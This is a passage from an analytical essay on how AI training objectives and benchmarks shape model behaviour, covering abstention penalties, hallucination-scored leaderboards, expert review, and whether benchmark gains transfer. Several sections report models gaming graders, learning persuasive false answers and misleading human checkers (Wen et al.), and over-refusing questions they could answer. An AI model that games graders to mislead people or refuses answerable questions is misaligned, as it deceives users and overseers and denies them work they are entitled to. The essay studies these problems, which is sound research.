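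They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a mix of questions where answering every one would lose points overall. They tracked 500 questions that the model was good at. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering one of them fell from 100% to under 1%, yet when forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

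Other teams have reduced hallucination with a penalty of 1 and avoided this collapse, perhaps because answering every question didn't lose points on their question sets. Che and colleagues instead make the model answer every question in training and state its confidence, and they hide low-confidence answers only after release. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy.

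The group comparison that DeepSeek popularised creates another problem because it divides each reward by the spread within the group. Suppose a model abstains on 15 of 16 attempts and answers wrongly on the other. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. A lab that sets a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is 90% sure may in effect be training it to answer when it is only 50% sure.

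He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reached the same diagnosis in October while trying to let users choose the confidence threshold. An earlier team had put the threshold in the prompt and found that it didn't affect the model's behavior. He and colleagues dropped the division and shrank the rewards for high thresholds as training went on, so that the largest penalties didn't dominate training. As the requested confidence rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model refused rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%.

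Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that wrong answers fell from about 26 to 10 per 100 questions, while right answers fell from about 55 to 41. The model also missed its accuracy target, reaching 81% when a user asked for 90%. But it hadn't lost ability. When told to answer every question, it scored less than one point below a model trained only to be right, and a 30-billion-parameter version showed no gap.

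A lab can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with changes to reinforcement learning, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a simple confidence filter showed answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and only 14.5% of those were wrong. The changes to reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results, although those runs took more than ten times as long. On a different set of factual questions, the selector still scored slightly worse than refusing everything. The small program that Nguyen and colleagues trained on models' internal signals had similar success, cutting refusals of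 answerable questions by a factor of 2.5.

These experiments involve fairly small models and short answers, so they don't show how a leading model would behave on a week-long project. But they suggest that a model can be trained to be honest without losing much accuracy. The more serious risk is that the model will refuse to answer too often, which depends heavily on details of the training method unrelated to the lab's intentions.

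### Benchmarks that subtract for errors

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so refusing to answer doesn't lower the score. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

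By the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46 but had the highest accuracy. Comparing the best score with earlier ones understates the progress, because in October the company removed questions that had become too easy. We can estimate the share of each kind of answer for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 from the published figures.

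| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or no answer | 37% | 10% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is nine percentage points more accurate than Gemini, but Gemini scores higher under any penalty above about half a point per error. Fable 5.1 may well know more, but a user who can't check the answers would be better off with Gemini.

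The benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to game, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score. The net score is harder to game, because refusing everything earns 0, which would raise a model's score only if it was below 0. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to have helped much so far, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones. But the penalty is fixed at 1, which may be fine for trivia but far too low for questions about drug doses.

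Some tests of longer work now penalize falsehoods too. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, consists of 120 private legal tasks. Three judges grade each document against a list of criteria, and a document that meets them all still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Without this rule, a model could get full credit for including the right points even if it made up others. But the scoring doesn't reward admitting ignorance. A memo that honestly leaves a question open and fails a criterion could get the same zero as one that invents a court case.

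### Work that experts check

Expert reviewers can judge much more than short factual answers. They can open a spreadsheet, run code and notice when a conclusion doesn't follow. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses expert review for 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and did the work themselves. Other experts in the field then compared an AI model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which.

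At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that was as good or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The professionals needed about seven hours for an average task, and OpenAI estimated that reviewing a result took an expert nearly two hours and cost about $86. Reviewing each of the 220 tasks in the public subset once would cost about $19,000 per model, which is affordable for a benchmark. But expert review is far too expensive and slow to use as a training reward. At the same rate, reviewing the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would have cost over $450 million and taken nearly 10 million hours. A lab that wants to train on expert judgment therefore still has to optimise a proxy, either a reward model trained to imitate experts' grades on a small sample or a set of criteria that experts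 write and a machine applies.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) described a test, apparently Surge AI's GDP.pdf, that takes the second approach. Its questions draw on 4,592 pages of documents, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one 95% of the time, independently, it would pass only 36% of the time. Experts spend time only on writing the criteria, which a lab can then reuse for every model.

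OpenAI also built an automatic grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Experts are therefore noisy judges too, like the software maintainers in METR's study.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares models' work on 220 tasks in pairs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600. In the late-2026 standings, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so these three are effectively tied. By the usual formula, a model rated 1866 would beat DeepSeek's model about 82% of the time. The ratings don't show whether the work is good enough to use, because this version compares models only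 with one another.

GDPval can reward presentation, as LMArena does. OpenAI found that telling GPT-5 to check the layout of its files and fix formatting faults raised its win rate by about five percentage points. Some of that gain is a real improvement, since a client won't accept a report full of black squares. But a reviewer comparing two long documents may well notice that one is neater before finding the mistake in its tax calculation.

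### Whole projects from the freelance market

The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 completed, paid freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost over $600. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

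When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. GDPval, released a month earlier, had a top score of nearly 48%. The two tests differ in task length, the kinds of files they require and how much guidance they give. A lab that followed only one of them would have thought its models either nearly ready to replace professionals or almost useless, depending on which it chose. The 2.5% figure is now too old to describe what agents can do.

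An all-or-nothing standard is hard to satisfy with style alone, and many early failures were basic, such as missing parts or files that wouldn't open. But the standard is a poor guide to training. An agent that improves from producing 20% of a good animation to 80% still scores zero, so a lab could make months of real progress without its score changing. Reviewers, who aren't the original clients, can also judge only whether a floor plan looks right and matches the brief, not whether the house would be pleasant to live in.

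FrontierCode 2.0 applies a similar test to programming, with 132 private tasks in real open-source projects. It grades models on whether a maintainer would accept their changes, which covers more than the faulty software tests in older benchmarks. The drawback is again that someone has to predict the maintainer's decision.

### Time saved and users who grow

Edwin Chen prefers an objective based on saving users' time and helping them grow instead of grading the work. In his interview with Every, he conceded that sessions and users are very easy to measure, but finding out whether a product improves people's lives is very hard and takes much longer. He didn't propose a formula or report any results.

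Time saved is easier to measure than quality, but people are bad at estimating it. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. A lab would therefore need to time similar tasks with and without the model, which means paying people to do some of the work without it. If the lab rewarded only short sessions, a model could score well by declaring a bad email finished. The measure therefore also has to include the quality of the result, which again requires a reviewer.

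A lab could measure growth by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model and testing them without AI months later. It could run a few such trials a year, but each would produce only one result for thousands of conversations, so the lab couldn't tell during training which replies had helped. A model could also raise the test scores by drilling users on whatever the test covers, as teachers do when their pay depends on exam results.

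The two goals also conflict. A model that writes a student's essay saves time, but making the student write it may do more good. Shipper suggested that delegating work to AI could be like driving everywhere instead of walking, and Chen replied that there is a time and a place for both. That is sensible advice for a person, but a lab still has to decide how much an hour saved is worth compared with a skill learned. Shipper also pointed out that many users get upset when Claude questions their instructions. A lab that adopted Chen's objective would therefore have to accept sometimes doing worse on the approval ratings that led OpenAI to release a flattering model.

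### When nobody can check the answer cheaply

All these objectives need someone or something to judge whether the work is right. This judgment can be unreliable even for trivia. Terven and colleagues had a person, helped by ChatGPT, review 150 of their automatically graded responses, and the reviewer found that the program had marked 40 correct responses wrong. The 150 responses weren't a random sample, so the overall error rate is probably different.

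A proper scoring rule teaches a model to predict the grader's verdict, which isn't always the truth. If the grader rejects a right answer with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b, the model does best by stating a confidence of

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a model has a 90% chance of being right, and the grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the model should report 72.5% confidence. This understates its chance of being right, which is a fairly harmless fault.

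The serious danger is that a model can choose answers the grader is likely to accept, even if they are false. If an honest attempt at a hard question has a 50% chance of being right, and the grader judges that attempt correctly, Damani and colleagues' formula gives it an expected reward of 0.25. If the model can also write a persuasive false answer that the grader accepts 80% of the time, the formula gives that answer an expected reward of 0.64 and trains the model to state 80% confidence in it.

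*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that ordinary training on human approval can make models better at getting people to accept wrong answers, even when nobody has asked the models to deceive. People had a few minutes to check each answer. After training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems, although the models had become no better at the tasks.

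A scoring rule works as Brier intended when a lab can wait for the outcome. For example, the lab can grade a forecast of next month's inflation with certainty once the figure is published. It can't grade a forecast about 2040 in time to train a model today.

A lab can also partly check a model's confidence without knowing the right answer, by testing whether it is consistent. If a model gives 70% confidence to Paris and 60% to Lyon as the answer to the same question, at least one number is too high. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the different ones. After training with their reward, the totals were close to 100% on the kind of question the model had trained on, but above 100% on other kinds. A model that repeats the same mistake every time would still pass this check.

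A more ambitious idea is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. However, the judges could rely on the debaters' quotations because a program checked them against the story. No such text exists for checking an argument about whether a new drug will still be safe after twenty years of use, so a lab that rewards the more convincing side may be rewarding only persuasion.

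## Whether benchmark gains carry over to other work

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, Moritz Hardt concedes that the usual criticisms of benchmarks are all true, including that they narrow research goals, that they are gamed, and that their scores don't hold up in the real world. He still thinks that benchmarks drove progress in AI. He argues that competing on leaderboards has been the field's main way of advancing, so anyone who believes that AI has really progressed must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

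A critic could accept this and still argue that the field would have advanced faster with better targets. Hardt's more useful argument is that a faulty test can still guide research well. Models' scores often change a lot on another dataset, but their ranking changes much less, and a researcher choosing between two designs needs only the ranking. In the toy formula S = C + T, the test-specific part T can be large without misleading researchers if it is about the same for every model.

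A shared test can also show that a field is on the wrong track. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in 1966 two leading AI researchers gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military agency that funded much of this research, began measuring progress with shared tests on data the researchers hadn't seen. In the first, on speech recognition in 1987, the most advanced AI systems couldn't beat "dumb" statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine. Shared tests helped move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning, although the poor result also helped bring on a long slump in funding.

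Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for benchmark-driven research. Their system far outperformed earlier methods in CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. CASP tests systems on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so doing well on it is very close to doing the useful work itself, which is less true of most benchmarks.

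### ImageNet and its opposite

ImageNet, the benchmark at the centre of AI research in the 2010s, measures how well programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. If models had scored well through tricks that worked only on ImageNet's own photographs, their ranking should have changed on new ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested the models on newly collected photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed. In one version of the new test, none of the top dozen models moved by more than one place.

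Those new images came from the same website as the old ones and had the same categories. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They chose 1,000 categories that ImageNet doesn't have, took pictures from a huge web crawl, and used software to match pictures to categories by their captions, with no human check. The two datasets differ so much that a program could tell which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

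They then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch, with the same limited budget for adjusting each one's settings. The nine ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Scores were much lower on ImageNot, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But on both datasets, the best design scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom. Across all nine, the improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

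Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that ImageNot could have led to the same improvements if it had been the field's benchmark. This is probably the best evidence against the slowdown claim from before the era of language models, because it suggests that the choice of benchmark hardly mattered. But the nine designs are the ones that became famous by doing well on ImageNet. They exclude any idea that researchers dropped in, say, 2014 because it did badly on ImageNet, and any that nobody tried because ImageNet didn't require it. The experiment shows that the nine designs were real improvements, but it can't show what researchers would have developed with a different benchmark.

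ImageNet gains carried over less well to practical tasks. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 ImageNet models on six tasks using images from scientific, medical and commercial work. Among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, a score ten points higher was associated with a gain of 2.9 points at classifying images of proteins in cells and 1.1 points at naming animals caught by camera traps. On the other four tasks, which included spotting melanoma and diagnosing diseased cassava leaves, the gain was half a point or less.

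One of those four, sorting satellite images, was nearly solved already, so better models had little room to improve. That doesn't explain the result for eye scans used to detect diabetic damage, because the winners of a public competition did clearly better on them than the ImageNet models. More training images and random changes to their colour and angle helped more with the scans than a newer design did. Early gains on ImageNet therefore helped almost everywhere, while later ones helped mainly with photographs from the web. We would expect this pattern if raising a score serves its purpose less well as the score gets higher. From a hospital's point of view, some of the later work on ImageNet probably diverted effort from more useful research.

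### When some models have prepared for the test

Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less trustworthy than ImageNet rankings were. ImageNet contestants all trained their models on the same pictures, but language models train on whatever their developers collect, so one model may have had far more training on a task than another. He compares ranking them to choosing between a good student who hasn't prepared for an exam and a weaker one who has.

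Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this preparation matters. They took 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and tested them on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They described each model's accuracy with the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log K − k₀) + θN

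where r is the score from random guessing, K is the computing power used in pretraining, and k₀ is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then gave every model the same extra training on questions like those in the tests, about 100,000 for the multiple-choice test and 600,000 for mathematics. The newer models' advantage disappeared. The older models improved greatly, some from scores no better than guessing, while the newer ones gained little, presumably because they had already trained on such questions.

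On two other tests, which score a model by the answer text to which it assigns the highest probability, newer models had no significant advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, a large advantage appeared. It came from the newer models being better at choosing among A, B, C and D, not from leaked answers, and they didn't necessarily know more. The researchers don't regard such preparation as cheating, and they compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

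Equal preparation also changed the models' ranking, although Hardt had found rankings reliable for images. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in what models could do with a given amount of computing power also became six times smaller.

In late 2023 and early 2024, much of what looked like better pretraining was better preparation for benchmarks. That is strong evidence that scores misled people about progress, but weaker evidence that they delayed it. The extra training needed very little computing power compared with pretraining, so including it from the start can't have used much of the labs' resources. A more worrying possibility is that some developers chose their whole mix of pretraining data by testing which mix scored best on benchmarks. If those tests mainly favored data that resembled the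 questions, a lot of careful research went into preparing for benchmarks. However, the study covers a short period, includes no models above 70 billion parameters, and predates models that reason at length before answering.

If benchmarks rank models differently because the models are unequally prepared, preparing them equally should make the rankings agree more. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models on practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time on average before the training and 88% after it.

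Pretrained models that were better at predicting ordinary text before any of this practice also tended to do better after it. This supports using next-word prediction to guide pretraining, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also means a developer could compare two such models without using a question-answering benchmark.

### Why a combined ranking can flip

Hardt's other reason for caution is that language models do many tasks, so a leaderboard has to combine many results into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks vote and the models are the candidates. Voting theory has long established that no method of combining rankings has every desirable property. For example, adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins.

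Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then someone adds models C and D, which are worse than B on every task, though both beat A on the third.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
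| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, though neither A nor B has changed. In experiments on 18 real benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the model rankings differ between tasks, the more such irrelevant changes affect the result. A broad benchmark therefore describes general capability better but is a less stable target. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this reversal, but the result then depends on how the leaderboard scales each test.

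### One number behind many scores

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which suggests that high scores reflect more than preparation for a particular test. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, each pair of which had at least five models in common. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch's write-up is inconsistent, since elsewhere it counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the same-category and different-category figures.

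This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness, and a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If D is 140 and a is 0.2, a model at 130 should score 12% and one at 150 should score 88%.

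Epoch estimates all these numbers together from models that have taken several of the same tests, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Because old, easy tests and new, hard ones can both contribute, Epoch can compare models released years apart. Faults in the tests carry over to the index, though, and Epoch warns that it can overrate a model whose developer has optimised for those tests.

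Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single overall score misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. The remaining components looked like noise.

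Two explanations fit this pattern, and they have opposite consequences for the slowdown claim. In the first, which Epoch calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. A lab that improves this ability by working on almost any sensible benchmark improves performance everywhere, so a poor choice of target does little harm. In the second, the "contingent" world, skills are separate, and models get better at everything only because developers work on each skill. Scores on every benchmark might still rise together, but models would lag at work that no benchmark covers. Epoch takes the second component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

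The correlations can't settle this, because newer and larger models do better at nearly everything. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, but developers improve both every year. If the shared trend has the same variance on both tests, and each skill also varies independently by the same amount, the correlation between the tests is

Var(trend) / (Var(trend) + Var(skill))

Scores on two benchmarks can be correlated because models improve on both over time, even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. If the variance from this trend is three times the variance from each skill, the correlation is 0.75, close to Epoch's median. But among models released in the same month, those better at one skill would be no more likely to be better at the other. Epoch acknowledges this problem and notes that its data for one benchmark span models from 2019 to late 2025.

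Model size causes the same problem. In his Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in a large set of scores from a leaderboard of open models seemed to be a proxy for model size. His alternative treats size as an influence on several separate abilities, and it better predicted scores on tests it hadn't used. The single factor that Zhang and colleagues found may also reflect size. After equal preparation, it explained 86% of the variation across all their models and 93% within a single family, where size is one of the main differences between models.

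These data cover only skills that someone has tested. If labs had neglected an untested skill, such as patience with confused customers or judgment about which research question to pursue, the correlations would look the same. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the general factor predicts the result, but it adds that outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

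### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

A direct experiment changes one model's training and measures what else changes, which avoids the problem of shared trends. Mathematics is a good subject to test because labs have put so much work into it and because, as Chen complained, a model can win olympiad medals and still mishandle a PDF. If models are like the over-specialised student in Sutskever's story, extra training in mathematics should help them with little else.

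In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas. Models tuned with reinforcement learning did better than those tuned on written solutions, but the models also differed in size and data, so the team ran a controlled comparison.

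Two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained on the same mathematics problems. One learned to copy a larger model's correct solutions. The other wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores on four tests in each group. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medicine, and "other tasks" includes following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

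| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Copying solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reward for right answers | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The 51.0% is the average of the four published scores. The paper prints 60.0, which appears to be a mistake.

Both versions got much better at mathematics, but the one that copied solutions lost more than half its score on other tasks. Its accuracy at following instructions fell from 69% to 42%. The two versions' mathematics scores differed by only four points, so a lab that tested only mathematics would have missed nearly all of the damage. Huan and colleagues found that copying changed the model's internal activity and choice of words far more than the reward did, even on unrelated questions. The reward mostly affected words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so".

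Both runs used the same problems, so the damage came from the training objective, meaning what the model had to do with each problem, and not from the choice of mathematics as the target. This fits Chen's report that training in a simulated office also improved a model's coding, and it suggests that a narrow target can produce fairly broad gains when the model earns its reward through its own attempts.

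However, the gains may be narrower than they appear from the averages. Much of the rise in "other reasoning" comes from one planning test, on which the untrained model scored 10.7% and the model trained with rewards scored 65.4%. Without that test, the model trained with rewards gained about 9.5 points and the model trained to copy solutions gained about 1. The untrained model may have scored low on the planning test because it couldn't plan, or because it hadn't learned to answer in the expected format.

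In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) suspected that the second explanation accounted for many reported gains. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with versions that other teams had tuned further for reasoning. In published scores, the tuned versions led by an average of 27 points.

Wang and Heckel then gave all the models, tuned or not, the same short training. Each model trained first on a single problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, it earned a reward whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often. After this training, the 27-point gap almost vanished, and the original model beat several of the tuned ones. To check that the models hadn't simply fitted the questions they trained on, Wang and Heckel repeated the training with half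 of one benchmark and tested on the other half. The scores were almost the same.

They conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. Their preparation rewards the original model's most common answer, which can only strengthen what the model already tends to get right. So although the preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it can't account for most of the original model's reasoning ability. That ability was mostly there before the tuning, and the tuning made it show up reliably. This reliability still helps users, who want a right answer the first time.

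The exception was a set of models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They kept their lead after all the models had received the same preparation. Copying solutions had done much harm in Huan and colleagues' experiment, but here its gains in mathematics lasted, though Wang and Heckel didn't check how it affected conversation or instruction-following. All these models are small by current standards. The experiments give good reason to doubt a claim of better reasoning that rests on a small open model's benchmark score, but they don't show that the leading labs' gains are equally hollow.

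### Proofs that nobody had written before

Familiarity is a weaker explanation for results outside benchmarks, the most impressive of which are in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) accompanied the release. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

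In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed another of OpenAI's October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

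A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. OpenAI also put both of its proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so their success didn't depend on a careless grader. Skill at contest problems has been followed by success at research problems, the kind of carry-over that critics of benchmarks doubted. We can't tell from these results which part of the training produced the skill, or from announcements of successes how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. But the results would be very hard to explain if years of chasing mathematics scores had produced only better test-taking.

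Benchmark gains are weaker evidence of progress on work that is difficult to check. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. With a proof checker, a lab can run 3,000 attempts and have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct proof. Someone who asks a model for a business strategy has no such checker, so a brilliant answer once in 1,000 attempts is almost worthless to them. Easy checks also help during training, because the lab can reward exactly what it wants.

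METR's capability report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, covers somewhat more varied work. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on its earlier tasks in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, as one would expect if gains on checkable work carry over. However, METR designed the tests itself, and most of the tasks involve software.

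### What happened to programmers' speed

Trials with working programmers measure something closer to economic value than benchmarks do. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers were 19% slower when they could use AI. Models already did well on coding benchmarks at the time, so the scores overstated the models' usefulness, at least for experts working on familiar code.

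Other programmers benefited even from older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to a code-suggesting AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. Less experienced developers gained more. The number of finished tasks is also a proxy for productivity, since developers can raise it by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

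METR repeated its experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. Even so, the estimate for the returning developers moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year. Scores on coding benchmarks, which are flawed, also rose over that period.

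METR's trial had become difficult to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured.

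## What past changes of objective did to the pace of progress

If a target wastes the same share of a field's effort every year, the loss doesn't show up on a graph of progress. If researchers could advance ten units a year but a bad target holds them to seven, the graph is a straight line with a slope of seven, and nobody can tell from it that progress could have been faster. A change of target is more informative because the slope may change too. AI researchers have changed their targets several times, and people were criticizing those targets long before language models.

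### Racing fruit flies

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. A month later, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", responded with *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in *Science* arguing that the field's fixation on winning tournaments "has come at scientific cost". The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple case researchers could learn from. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

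McCarthy named three habits of human chess players that he thought programs would need for harder problems. People ignore most possible moves. They notice when a move is bad for the same reason as one they have already rejected. They divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each part somewhat separately. Early programs had the first habit, and at least one had the second. Programmers dropped the first habit around 1969 because their programs sometimes threw out good moves, and computers had become fast enough to check every move.

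A program can check every sequence of moves only when each position has few moves. With about 40 moves in a chess position, looking six moves ahead means checking 40⁶, or about 4 billion, sequences. Go has up to 361 moves in a position, so looking equally far ahead can mean checking more than 500,000 times as many. Go programs were still weak in 1997, and McCarthy took this as a sign of what chess programmers had failed to learn.

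He was partly right. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used a neural network to pick out promising moves, although nobody had programmed it to divide the board into parts. But it needed deep neural networks and far more computing power than anyone had in the 1970s. Better chess research might have taught people a lot without leading to strong Go programs much sooner. Tournament chess was also a small part of AI.

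By 1989, McCarthy was already complaining in a draft paper that chess programming had become partly a sport and partly a business (McCarthy, 1989). He proposed keeping the contest but admitting only programs that used very little computation. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 similarly scores models on how many actions they need.

### A test that hardly anyone was working toward

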